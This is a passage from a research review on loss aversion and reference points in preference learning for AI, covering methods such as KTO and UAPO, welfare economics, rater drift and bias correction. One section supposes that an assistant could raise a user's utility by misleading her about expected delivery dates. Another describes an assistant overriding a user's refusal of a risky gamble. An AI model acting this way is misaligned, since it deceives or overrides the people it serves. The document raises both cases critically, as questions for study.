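Online training produced win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training on an instruction-following test. The new versions closed this gap using the same offline data. According to Liu and colleagues, this requires data whose answers the original model was already fairly likely to produce.

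The results are impressive, but the evidence that they come from modeling human perception is indirect. Liu and colleagues assume that people distort the probabilities of text in the same way as the probabilities of winning money, because there are too many possible outputs to measure the distortion for text. Their method also let them collect fresh answers up to 64 times less often in mathematical training. A program checks the answers there, so human utility seems irrelevant, as they note. This suggests that more stable training may explain much of the benefit.

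### Learned anchors and fairer comparisons

If a single reference point is too crude, a model could learn one for each question. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, developed a method called UAPO that does this. If a is the learned anchor, the loss for a pair is

−log σ(r(preferred) − a) − log σ(a − r(rejected))

The goal of training is therefore to put the good answer above the anchor and the bad one below it. In one of their examples, a question about prime numbers had a good answer at −9.9, an anchor at −10.8 and a bad answer at −11.6. For a request to explain every machine learning algorithm, the good answer was at −11.3, the anchor at −19.9 and the bad answer at −21.7. If both prompts had shared the anchor of −10.8, the method would have treated the good answer to the second as bad.

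Wang and colleagues compared the methods on three models. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 24.5 | 34.1 | 61.7 |
| DPO | 20.5 | 41.2 | 68.8 |
| UAPO | 23.1 | 41.2 | 70.2 |

KTO beat DPO on one model and clearly lost on the other two. The win is uncertain because another team had reported 26.8% for DPO on Mistral. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the GPT version used in the evaluation. In the tests of RePO, the regret-based method described earlier, KTO scored well above DPO on the same benchmark, so the ranking seems to depend on the model, the data and the settings.

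The learned anchor brought modest gains over DPO on Mistral and Gemma and none on Llama. Wang and colleagues also swapped the good and bad labels in 40% of the training pairs and trained with SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use the original model. Adding an anchor reduced the resulting drop in length-adjusted win rate on both models they tested, but on Llama the unadjusted win rate fell by 12.2% with the anchor and 2.9% without it.

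People probably expect a better answer to a simple request than to an impossible one, so an anchor that varies with the question may be closer to how they judge answers. But UAPO fits its anchor to best separate good answers from bad ones in training, so the anchor could be far from the quality that any rater expected.

Small differences between methods may also reflect how carefully researchers tuned each one. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, gave a range of methods the same preparation and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. After tuning, they all performed about as well as DPO or worse. The most important factor was whether a method compared two answers or scored each separately.

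KTO wasn't among the methods they list, but a close relative called APO-Zero was. Its loss is

−σ(β·r(preferred)) + σ(β·r(rejected))

With equal weights and z₀ set to zero, KTO's loss on a pair is the same apart from a constant. The study therefore gives some reason to doubt that KTO's curve beats DPO when pairs are available and both methods are well tuned, but it doesn't test the effect of the reference point. It also doesn't affect the main practical argument for KTO, that it can use unpaired feedback.

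Researchers continue to use KTO for that reason. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts it to diffusion language models, and *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes it as widely used. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that its own method beat KTO on a set of human preferences collected by Anthropic, but developers of a new method have an interest in showing that it performs better.

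### Are AI raters loss averse?

A correction for human loss aversion might be wrong when a language model supplies the labels, even if the estimate of people's loss aversion is right. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models from four families, including versions of Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen, on six biases. Each item described a managerial decision in two versions that differed only in a detail that shouldn't affect the choice. The models answered each version ten times on a numbered scale. The score ran from −1 to 1, and a positive score meant that the detail moved the answer in the direction expected of people.

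For loss aversion, the average was −0.586, and all seven models tended toward the opposite of the human pattern. But only five items tested this bias, and the results varied greatly between them. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.914 to 0.031, so the reversal is not statistically significant. Kraishan hypothesizes that the models simply chose the option with the higher average payoff. Earlier work with the same benchmark found biases in the human direction.

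The models in this study made their own choices rather than rating others' answers. A model might show no aversion to losses in a business decision and still penalize a factual error more than it rewards a good explanation. Developers who use AI raters would have to measure that directly, by checking how much the ratings change when an answer gains a merit or a fault of about the same size.

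## Is loss aversion a mistake or part of what people want?

Suppose an assistant knew a user's consumption utility, reference point and exact λ, and could predict all of her choices. It would still have to decide whether to serve her consumption utility alone or her total utility, which includes gain-loss utility.

### One routine, two targets

The user spends half an hour every evening planning the next day on paper. The assistant could do the planning instead. The routine gives her 6 units of consumption utility a week as a quiet break, and the free time would give her 8, so switching would raise her consumption utility by 2 units a week.

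At first, though, she would miss the routine. With η = 1 and λ = 2.25, the free time brings an extra gain of 8 and the missing break brings an extra loss of 13.5, so her total utility falls by 3.5 units a week. If her reference point moves after four weeks, she then feels neither gain nor loss, and is 2 units a week better off than under the old routine. She wouldn't want to go back, because that would lower her total utility by 14 units in the first week.

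| How long she would use the new system | Change in consumption utility | Change in total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | +16 | −6 |
| 11 weeks | +22 | 0 |
| 52 weeks | +104 | +82 |

If she needs the plans for only eight more weeks because she is about to change jobs, an assistant that serves consumption utility should take over the planning, while one that serves total utility should leave her routine alone. If she needs them for a year, both assistants should take over, even though she would refuse if she judged by how the first week would feel.

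More data on her trades wouldn't settle which target is right. It might not even be enough to calculate her total utility, because simple trades can't separate η from λ. An η of 2 and a λ of about 1.94 would fit the same trades, but she would then lose 5.25 units of utility in each of the first four weeks and need 14.5 weeks to break even instead of 11.

### Reasons to correct loss aversion

Loss-averse choices can reverse when only the description of the options changes. Suppose a car asks its owner to choose between a safer and a faster driving style. She picks the safer style when the car describes the alternative as giving up safety, and the faster style when it describes the alternative as giving up speed. At most one of those choices can be best for her, and if the car obeyed both, its driving style would depend on how it worded the question.

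People also adapt. The user will miss her routine for four weeks, but her choice today could commit her for years. If she gives the first weeks too much weight, she'll turn down a change she would later be glad of.

The user could also be wrong about how the loss would feel. Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, describe an influential study by Kermer and colleagues (2006), which concluded that people avoid losses because they wrongly expect them to hurt. This would be a reason for correction under either target. If the user's choices imply a loss of 13.5 units but she would hardly notice the missing routine, an assistant meant to maximise her total utility should use the loss she would feel rather than the one she expects.

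### Reasons to respect it

According to Reck and Seibold, more recent evidence suggests that the pain of a loss is real, and brain studies link it to activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. But experiments that compare this pain with the pleasure of an equal gain have had mixed results, so the pain may not be twice as strong as the pleasure.

People may also approve of their own loss aversion. Someone who keeps a late parent's watch instead of trading it for a better one may think their reluctance to part with it is right. A machine that treated this reluctance as an error would replace the person's values with a simpler set.

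If gain-loss utility is real and expectations set the reference point, as Kőszegi and Rabin hold, the assistant could also tell the user about the change a month in advance. By the time it happens, she expects it and no longer experiences it as a loss, although the news itself may disappoint her. An assistant that served only consumption utility would have no reason to warn her.

An assistant that aims to increase a user's total utility could do so by lowering her expectations. A parcel that arrives on Friday is two days late if she expected it on Wednesday, but three days early if the assistant told her to expect it the following Monday. Kőszegi and Rabin assume rational expectations, which rules out fooling people indefinitely. A real user might believe the assistant for a long time, so a designer who makes total utility the target would need a separate rule against misleading her.

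### Choices that hold in every frame

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to avoid deciding which feelings are real by defining welfare in terms of choices alone. Bernheim defends this approach elsewhere by arguing that measures of well-being face serious conceptual difficulties.

Their rule ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the worse one when the better one is available. Let X be a set of options, d the frame in which the person chooses, and C(X, d) the options they are willing to choose. Then

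x is better than y if y is not in C(X, d) for any X and d in which both x and y are available

A frame, or "ancillary condition", is a feature of the situation that may affect a person's choice but that a planner doesn't count as part of the outcome. Examples are the time of the decision, an arbitrary number the person has just seen, and a label that marks one option as the status quo. Bernheim and Rangel proved that these rankings never form a cycle, so a planner can't make a series of "improvements" that leads back to the start. They also proved that any other ranking that never overrules a person's choices is less informative.

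If the car owner weights speed and safety equally and has a λ of 2, then, ignoring random errors, the faster style is better when it adds more than 2 units of speed for each unit of safety lost, and the safer style is better when the faster style adds less than 0.5. Between those ratios, her choice depends on which style she is used to, so the rule doesn't rank the two styles.

The gap can be wide. For the median Danish driver described earlier, an assistant that followed the rule could recommend a toll road that saves an hour if the toll is below 8.7 kroner and advise against it if the toll is above 38.4 kroner, but it would have no advice about tolls in between.

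Real answers also contain random errors, and a noisily rational person picks every option some of the time. Bernheim and Rangel's rule, applied literally, would therefore never rank one option above another. A learner would have to use the option the person picks most often in each frame, which departs slightly from their definition.

In the planning example, the user would refuse the switch today and refuse to switch back in two months, so neither system is better by this rule. The rule therefore gives the assistant no grounds for either replacing her routine or keeping it. Leaving the decision to her seems sensible, but that requires a further principle.

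A planner can reduce the ambiguity by leaving out some choices, such as those people make when a situation confuses or manipulates them, but the choices themselves don't show which ones to leave out. For example, the assistant could ignore the user's refusal today because she hasn't tried the new system, or her refusal in two months because she will have forgotten what she liked about the old one. Bernheim and Rangel discuss similar conflicts between choices at different times and conclude that patterns of choice can't resolve them.

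They do suggest deciding what counts as a frame by asking whether a condition would stay the same if someone else made the decision. The colour of a car would stay the same, but the wording of a question to the buyer would not, because nobody would be asking the buyer.

Loss aversion can fall on either side of this line. If the user is reluctant only because of how the assistant phrased its offer, the frame causes her reluctance. If she has planned on paper for years, she will miss it whoever makes the decision, so the pain of giving it up is arguably part of the outcome. This distinction seems useful for a learner, which can discount the effect of wording while treating an attachment to something familiar as evidence of what the person would lose by changing. But Bernheim and Rangel leave the analyst to decide exactly where to draw the line, and it will often be hard to tell how much of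 a person's reluctance comes from each source.

### Policies that are good either way

Reck and Seibold make the disputed judgement explicit. In their model, a person chooses an amount x of some good and spends the remaining money, y, on everything else. The person's welfare is

U* = u(x) + y + π·v(x, r)

where u(x) is the consumption utility of the good and v(x, r) is the gain-loss utility of having x when the reference point is r. If loss aversion is a genuine preference, π is 1. If it is a bias, π is 0. The person behaves as if π were 1 in both cases, so behaviour can't reveal it. Reck and Seibold instead look for policies that are good whichever value is right.

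They apply the model to retirement in Germany, where many people stop working exactly at the official "normal" retirement age, and financial incentives don't explain why. In the simplest version of the model, people use that age to judge how many years of leisure they should have, and experience later retirement as a loss of leisure.

Raising the normal age by a year lowers this reference point. If π is 1, people benefit because they compare their leisure with a lower standard. If π is 0, they benefit because the new age counteracts the loss aversion that had led them to retire too early. A larger pension for those who retire late is harder to judge. A large increase would help to correct loss aversion if it is a bias, but if it is a preference, the increase would distort people's decisions and could cost the pension system too much. In the journal version, Reck and Seibold (2026) limit their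 favourable conclusion about the retirement age to local increases.

A designer may therefore not always need to settle whether loss aversion is a mistake, but this depends on the form of gain-loss utility, and two forms can fit the same behaviour. For example, someone might be willing to pay €15 for each hour of free time up to her usual amount and only €10 for each hour beyond it. If an hour costs €12, she buys her usual amount.

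If an hour is worth €10 to her and the fear of a loss adds €5, she buys too much free time, and a lower reference point would help her. But she may instead value an hour at €15 and undervalue anything beyond what she is used to, which Reck and Seibold call gain discounting. In that case she buys too little, and a higher reference point would help. They consider loss aversion more likely because of evidence from psychology and neuroscience, but her purchases alone don't show which explanation is right.

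When a loss in one good comes with a gain in another, as in the planning example, neither a higher nor a lower reference point is always better. Under fairly general conditions, the best reference point is the choice that maximises consumption utility, whether π is 0 or 1. By that standard, the user would be best off accustomed to automatic planning. But the model compares reference points at a single moment and leaves out any disutility from moving between them, so it can't show whether the change would be worth four unpleasant weeks.

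### When caution is the best policy

Behaviour that looks loss averse can also be the best way to pursue an ordinary goal. In Chen's model, an agent has a stock of points, which could represent savings. If the stock falls to zero, the game ends with a penalty. On each turn the agent can play safe, which changes the stock by a fixed amount, or gamble, winning W points with probability p and otherwise losing L points. Its reward is the change in the stock, and it maximises the expected total, discounting later rewards. It has no loss aversion, no curved utility function and no distorted view of the odds.

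In the main example, playing safe adds 1 point. The gamble has a 65% chance of adding 24 points and a 35% chance of subtracting 30, so it adds 5.1 on average. The discount factor is 0.95 and the penalty is 100. The agent's best choice is still to play safe at the 30 lowest levels of the stock, where one loss would end the game. Far from zero, the agent's discounted future gains total about 5.1/(1 − 0.95) = 102 points, and near zero a single loss would forfeit them.

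To measure the asymmetry, Chen compares how much a loss and a win would change the value of the agent's future. If V(S) is the value of a stock of S under the best policy, the ratio is

λ*(S) = (V(S) − V(S − L)) / (V(S + W) − V(S))

As the stock grows, the ratio settles at

(z^(−L/W) − 1) / (1 − z)

where z is the number between 0 and 1 that solves

γ·(p·z + (1 − p)·z^(−L/W)) = 1

and γ is the discount factor. In the example, z is about 0.60 and the ratio is 2.23. Most of the asymmetry comes from the catastrophe, since the ratio would still be 2.14 if wins and losses were the same size.

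How close the ratio comes to Tversky and Kahneman's loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 depends on the numbers in the example. With equal wins and losses, the ratio is 1.55 when p is 0.55 and 4.34 when p is 0.80. An experimenter also wouldn't measure this ratio from the agent's choices, because far from zero the catastrophe is too remote to matter and the agent always gambles. Chen warns against reading the ratio as an estimate of the psychological coefficient.

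The agent plays safe near zero when both actions add points on average and the gamble adds more. When both actions lose points on average and playing safe loses less, the agent does best to gamble near zero, because playing safe leads to slow but certain ruin. It gambled near zero in all 69 cases of this kind that Chen tested. This resembles the pattern in prospect theory, where people avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses.

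Correcting for loss aversion could discard information about a person's goal. Suppose a woman with $250 in the bank and rent due refuses a gamble with a 65% chance of winning $240 and a 35% chance of losing $300. On average, the gamble would gain her $51. A learner that uses a λ of 2, counting losses twice as heavily as gains, would attribute her refusal to loss aversion, because the probability-weighted loss counts as 210 and the win as only 156. After correcting for this, it would rate the gamble as good for her and might accept it on her behalf. But she refused because losing would mean missing her rent, so the correction would remove evidence of how much she wants to keep her home.

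A learner might tell the two explanations apart by checking whether the person becomes less cautious as she gets richer. With $10,000 in the bank, someone who only fears eviction should accept the gamble, but someone who is loss averse about any change in her money should still refuse it.

Chen does not claim that human loss aversion is optimal. The model leaves out framing and reference points, so it can't justify a preference that reverses with the wording of a question. The model matters most when a person could permanently lose something, such as their home, savings or health. The car owner might be reluctant to give up safety for a similar reason.

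### Asking people which reactions they endorse

A learner could also rely on people's own judgements of when they are irrational. Armstrong, who helped prove that biases can't be distinguished from goals by behaviour alone, proposes this in *Learning (meta-)preferences*. The learner starts with the preferences that a person's behaviour suggests and adjusts them for bias, counting a reaction as a bias only if the person considers it one at some level.

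Some of these judgements are about influences people would rather not have, such as prejudice or worry. Others are about qualities people want their decisions to have, such as consistency over time. The judgements can conflict. For example, many people think a choice between two desserts shouldn't depend on a third they don't order. But a guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy breaks this rule, because the choice depends on the larger slice left behind, and most people would probably approve. Armstrong's proposal gives priority to the higher-level judgement, which in this case is that the rule doesn't apply to choices made out of politeness.

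The user who plans on paper might say her reluctance is just nerves and want the assistant to disregard it, or she might say that the evening ritual matters to her. She could also endorse her reluctance to give up the ritual but not her reluctance to cancel an unused subscription. Letting users make these distinctions is more flexible than choosing a single value of π for everyone and every kind of loss.

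But the assistant can influence her answer by how it words the question. "Do you want fear of change to hold you back?" and "Should I ignore what you would miss?" invite opposite replies. To avoid manipulation, Armstrong suggests inferring preferences from data the machine could not have influenced, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. That would be safer, but a year of behaviour may reveal little about whether someone approves of their own loss aversion. The proposal also doesn't settle how to weigh people's judgements about their preferences against the preferences themselves when both are strong. Armstrong recommends a conservative approach that stays close to the judgements people feel most strongly about.

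### Standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that preferences are the right target. They list loss aversion among the systematic effects that the noisy-rational model misses, but they don't think a longer list of biases would solve the problem. In their view, people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and those preferences change over time and between contexts. The user's two refusals may not reflect a settled preference that a learner could discover.

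"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, and that everyone with a stake in a system should help negotiate its standards. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant, not to maximise its user's preferences. In the planning example, a good assistant would presumably explain what it could do, offer a trial and let the user decide. It could do this without knowing whether gain-loss utility is real.

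The approach is less helpful when the assistant has to act on someone's behalf. The people negotiating a standard for financial advisers, for example, would still have to decide how much a client's dread of losses should count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a broad review and research agenda, not as a decisive argument.

### Whose attitude to risk should an assistant use?

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) examines this question for AI systems that act with little supervision. The report, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities with funding from OpenAI, focuses on people who care more about avoiding the worst outcomes than about achieving the best ones. This attitude isn't quite loss aversion, because it doesn't require a reference point, but it raises the same problem of whether to copy an attitude or correct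 it.

In one of their examples, a financial adviser puts a cautious client's retirement savings into an extremely risky bet, which pays off and leaves the client with slightly more money than a safe investment would have earned. The client has still lost something of value if they care about not running such risks, but not if they value caution only as a means of getting money. Deciding between these two interpretations is close to choosing between total utility and consumption utility.

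Clatterbuck and colleagues draw on the philosopher Johanna Thoma to distinguish three views about taking risks on another person's behalf. Under the first, the decision-maker can use any reasonable attitude to risk. Under the second, they must use one particular attitude, and under the third, they must adopt the attitude of the person they act for. The third view fits an assistant that represents its user, for instance by sending emails and arranging meetings in the user's name. An assistant that is a tool for getting good results could instead come in a few versions with different levels of caution, and users could choose between them after seeing how each had performed.

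Even an assistant that represents its user should not copy every attitude the user has. For example, a self-driving car should not drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit because its owner likes to. A user's attitudes may also conflict. Someone may be cautious both about each investment and about how much money they will have in retirement, but choosing the safest investment every time makes a small pension more likely.

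The report reproduces an illustration by the brokerage firm Charles Schwab of how $10,000 would have grown between 1970 and 2014. A portfolio with 30% in stocks would have reached $389,519, with a maximum loss of 14% along the way, and one with 80% in stocks would have reached $892,028, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. An adviser who defers to the client's dislike of short-term losses would choose the first portfolio, while one who defers to the client's fear of a poor retirement might choose the second. An adviser who wants to defer to the client therefore still has to decide which of the client's attitudes to follow.

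## How should feedback be collected and used when judgements depend on context?

A designer can change the questions, prepare the raters differently, give some answers less weight, or make the machine act more cautiously on what it infers. These measures address different errors, and most of the ones researchers have tested do little about a shifted reference point.

### Asking the same trade from both sides

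Suppose a developer wants to know how raters weigh accuracy against friendliness in a chatbot's answers. Usually a rater picks between a more accurate answer and a friendlier one, and nobody records what the rater judged them against. In a two-sided design, some raters would first work with the more accurate version of the chatbot until it felt normal, then say whether they would swap it for the friendlier one. Others would start with the friendlier version and consider the opposite swap.

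The developer would randomize each rater's starting version and question order, and store both with every answer. It would also help to ask raters what they expect before they judge anything, to check whether the starting version has become their reference point.

As the driving example showed, answers from both starting points can separate loss aversion from the weights. Random starting points also help a learner that has no model of loss aversion. The car owner who weights speed and safety equally and has a λ of 2 picks the faster style in 38% of trials if she is used to the safer one, and in 88% if she is used to the faster one. With half the answers from each starting point, she picks it in 63% of trials. Without loss aversion she would pick it in 62%, so the learner gets almost exactly the right answer.

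The match isn't always this close, but the majority choice is always right if loss aversion is equally strong for both qualities. From the safer side, the advantage of the faster style is 1.5·w1 − λ·w2. From the faster side, it is λ·1.5·w1 − w2. The sum is

(1 + λ)·(1.5·w1 − w2)

which has the same sign as the true advantage. In the noisy-rational model, two probabilities add up to more than 1 exactly when the two advantages add up to more than zero, so the better style gets more than half of the choices.

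This works only if the developer randomises the reference point people actually use. Showing two answers in random order helps if raters compare the second with the first, but does nothing if they compare both with the answer they hoped for. Some distortion also remains if people are more loss averse about one quality than the other, as the Danish drivers were.

Measuring loss aversion takes more labels than cancelling it. A λ of 2 lowers the sum of the owner's two acceptance rates from 1 to 0.5. The car needs about 14 independent answers from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If λ is only 1.2, the rates add up to 0.88 and the car needs about 270 answers from each side. Few people would answer one question hundreds of times, so a developer would usually have to pool raters and measure only their average loss aversion.

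A cheaper plan is to ask only a sample of the questions from both starting points. Repeating 1,000 of 10,000 comparisons with the starting point reversed requires 10% more labels, although the time raters need to get used to a new starting point may cost more than the labels do. Asking the same person both times removes differences between people, but that person may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent.

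The Danish survey used this kind of design for travel. Two experiments on feedback for AI systems used parts of it. Dandekar and colleagues changed what people expected of a car, but no participant judged the clips under both expectations. The other experiment changed the wording of the question but not the starting point.

Changing the question can also reveal preferences that ordinary choices hide. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) studies people who give in to temptation. Someone who wants salad but expects to order cake might prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve cake. A learner that sees only what people order, and assumes they are rational, can't recover what they wanted beforehand. Asking people to compare whole menus can reveal it, if they foresee their own temptation. For n items, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to n² log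 n, or n log n if an approximate answer is enough. Going from 10 items to 20 therefore takes about 5 times as many comparisons in the first case and 2.6 times as many in the second.

Milli's result doesn't cover loss aversion, but a similar change of timing might help with that. The car's owner could choose between the two driving styles before she collects the car, when she isn't yet used to either.

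### Teaching raters to answer as the algorithm assumes

A developer can try to get people to judge in the way a preference model assumes, rather than change the model to match how they already judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a delivery game like the one described earlier. Participants learned the rewards and then compared pairs of short clips. The researchers tried to get some participants to judge by partial return, the reward collected within the clip, and others by regret, the shortfall from the best available behaviour.

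They tried three methods. In one, they displayed each clip's partial return or regret on screen, without telling people to use it. In another, they taught people to calculate the figure and let them practise with feedback. In the mildest, they replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about which path had better immediate outcomes, or which reflected better decision-making.

| What changed | People per group | Moved answers towards partial return? | Moved answers towards regret? |
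|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on the screen | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, same game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Wording of the question | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Slightly, not significant |

The regret training may have failed to carry over to the new game because it tired people out. Those who received it reported more trouble concentrating than those trained on partial return. The training also had less room to help, since untrained people already judged largely by regret.

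In most of these experiments, the learner also inferred a better reward function from the influenced answers than from the control group's. The exception was the group trained on partial return in the same game. They followed the model closely, but the learner did worse with their answers than with those of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identification problem with partial return described earlier. Getting people to follow a model more closely therefore doesn't help if the model leaves the goal ambiguous.

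Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked another group which path they would "prefer to start with", to get them to judge by where the van ended up, luck included. The shift in that direction was not significant, but the answers moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck.

The p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the tests treat each answer as a separate observation and most groups had only nine or ten people. The experiments also involved sequences of moves, whereas most chatbot training uses single answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the differences between these models to largely disappear for single answers.

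A more basic objection is that such methods may change what people say without revealing what they want. A rater who is told to look at immediate outcomes will report on those, even if they care about something else. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their methods don't change a person's reward function, only how the person turns it into an answer. An algorithm has to interpret answers using some model of how people answer, so its interpretation will be more accurate if people follow that model.

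The better reward functions support this reply, but only for goals that the researchers had taught and could check. Nobody can check the result in the same way when raters express their own values. Loss aversion strengthens the objection, because if the car's owner cares about what she would miss, telling her to ignore it removes part of what she values from the data.

For future work, they suggest collecting separate sets of judgements under different models, since each set may contain information that the other lacks. This would avoid some of this difficulty. A developer could, for instance, ask some raters which answer is more useful and others which answer falls further short of what they expected. The second set would show where expectations matter, and raters would not have to suppress them.

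Developers can also give raters AI assistance. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) argues that getting better reasoning from raters depends mainly on how their interaction with the AI is designed, and describes the results so far as mixed. In one study it cites, an AI critic did better than individual people, but people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone. Assistance might introduce a new reference point, for example if an AI critic lists one answer's faults before the rater has read the other.

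### Watching for drift during a session

Raters can answer even well-designed questions differently as a session goes on. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long exposure to distressing material changes what raters reward, and predict that raters will increasingly prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. They have no results yet, and most evidence of strain from this kind of work comes from content moderators, not from people who compare chatbot answers.

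Their calculation shows why a large number of raters wouldn't remove the effect. If a share f of the answers come from people in the altered state, and that state raises the probability of preferring a certain kind of answer by δ, the overall rate rises by

f·δ

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, raters who would have been evenly split prefer that kind of answer 53% of the time. A reward model fitted to these labels scores that kind 0.12 higher than the other. Training can then enlarge the effect. With a penalty of strength 0.1 for moving away from the original model, the odds of writing that kind of answer rise by a factor of e^1.2, or about 3.3, so a model that would have written the two kinds equally often writes the favoured kind 77% of the time.

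Shared working conditions also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Testing the reward model on more answers from the same workforce wouldn't reveal the shift, because those answers contain it too.

In the audit, a developer could use timestamps and rater identities in the records to check whether a person's preferences drift within a session, and whether many raters change together after an event such as new instructions. Stable preferences, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, would count against the hypothesis. However, the pilot study that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan uses the outputs of three versions of a language model, so it can't show whether any rater's preferences changed.

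The same records could help developers study reference points. If raters compare each answer with the one before, the effect of an unusually bad answer should fade within a few questions, while fatigue or distress would build up more slowly. Developers could test for both by putting the same pair of answers at random places in different sessions. The records would show that judgements had shifted, but developers would need a further experiment to show that a reference point was the cause.

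### Giving biased answers less weight

A learner can also discount answers that look biased. The usual noisy-rational model has a single β for everyone. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead give every answer its own β, using a language model as a judge. The judge receives the question, the two options and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

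β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k·(t − D)))

where t is the threshold at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and t = 0.5, for example, a choice with a D of 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and counts almost fully. A choice with a D of 0.9 gets a β of 0.02 and hardly counts.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring. Their simulated raters preferred the biased option three times as often as the correct one. On the larger of two data sets, a language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before either kind of training, less than 2% of the time after the usual training, and 67.6% of the time after training with the adjusted β.

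The method depends heavily on how well the judge recognises each type of bias. Accuracy improved by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by one point at most for the four types where the judge was right less than 55% of the time. The researchers also used examples with known answers to calibrate the judge on the larger data set and to choose k and t. Such examples are easy to find for errors in probability but much harder to find for trade-offs between speed and safety.

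The judge probably couldn't detect a shifted reference point, because it has no information about what the rater was used to. Suppose it flags the car's owner as possibly loss averse and halves β for every refusal. In the earlier example with 62 refusals and 38 acceptances, the odds were 163,000 to 1 in favour of double weight for safety. The adjustment changes them to 33 to 1 in favour of equal weights. This is an improvement if the owner is loss averse, but an owner who really does count safety double would typically give the same answers, and the car would then underestimate how much weight she gives safety.

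Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret answers only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is reasonable for errors such as judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, but it is weaker for loss aversion, because researchers disagree about whether loss aversion is an error.

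The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has called for more research on systematic human error in feedback. The ideas in its *Cognitive Science* research agenda include weighting answers by the rater's confidence, pooling several raters, letting them discuss their preferences first, and giving them more time to reflect. Pooling and confidence weighting should help most with random mistakes. Neither removes a bias that most raters share, and someone who hates giving up safety may be very confident about it. AISI also assumes that every output has a true quality that people could in theory know. This assumption leaves out the hardest part of disputes about whether to count a person's sense of loss.

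### Correcting for flipped labels

Another group of methods assumes that some labels have simply been reversed, for instance because the rater was distracted. If p is the probability that a person truly prefers an answer, and ε is the probability that the label flips, the probability of seeing that answer marked as preferred is

(1 − ε)·p + ε·(1 − p)

Older variants of DPO, such as cDPO and rDPO, use the same ε, the probability that a label is flipped, for every pair. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate ε for each pair from the lengths of the answers, how predictable their text is, and how far apart the model scores them. Their method, FA-DPO, ignores a pair when ε is one half and learns the opposite of the label when ε is higher.

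They tested it by flipping labels in UltraFeedback, then measuring how often a small, 1-billion-parameter model correctly ranked the answers in untouched pairs.

| Method | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| cDPO | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% |
| rDPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

The results are striking, but the test suited the method. To choose which labels to flip, the researchers used a formula based on the same kinds of features that FA-DPO uses, although they gave FA-DPO only the lengths. They also prove that the method learns either the right preferences or the right flip probabilities when it is given the other, but not that it will learn both when it starts with neither.

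A model of flipped labels can't account for loss aversion. Without loss aversion, the car's owner would pick the faster style in 62% of trials, so flipping her answers can only produce rates between 38% and 62%. To match the 38% she shows when she is used to the safer style, the learner would have to assume that every answer was reversed. No flip probability ε gives the 88% she shows when she is used to the faster style, so recording her starting point and letting ε depend on it wouldn't help.

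Correcting for loss aversion therefore requires a model of the bias. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) discusses modelling how raters depart from ideal judgement and correcting for it. The paper lists risk aversion among human biases, but describes learning a model of the biases as ambitious. Its broader plan is to have AI systems help people judge other AI systems, and to add monitoring and limits on access in case the trained system still has the wrong goals.

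### Acting while the goal is uncertain

A machine often has to act before anyone has settled whether a person is loss averse. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* recommends keeping every reward function that fits the feedback and choosing the action whose worst result is least bad. If R is the set of rewards that fit and L(r, x) is what the person loses from action x when r is their true reward, the machine picks the x that minimises

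the maximum of L(r, x) over all r in R

In the earlier design problem, the car can gain 15 units of speed, 10 units of safety, or any mixture in between. Its owner's answers fit either equal weights on speed and safety with a λ of 2, or double weight on safety with no loss aversion. The table compares each design with the best one for that owner.

| Design | Loss if weights are equal | Loss if safety counts double |
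|---|---|---|
| 15 units of speed | 0 | 5 |
| 10 units of safety | 5 | 0 |
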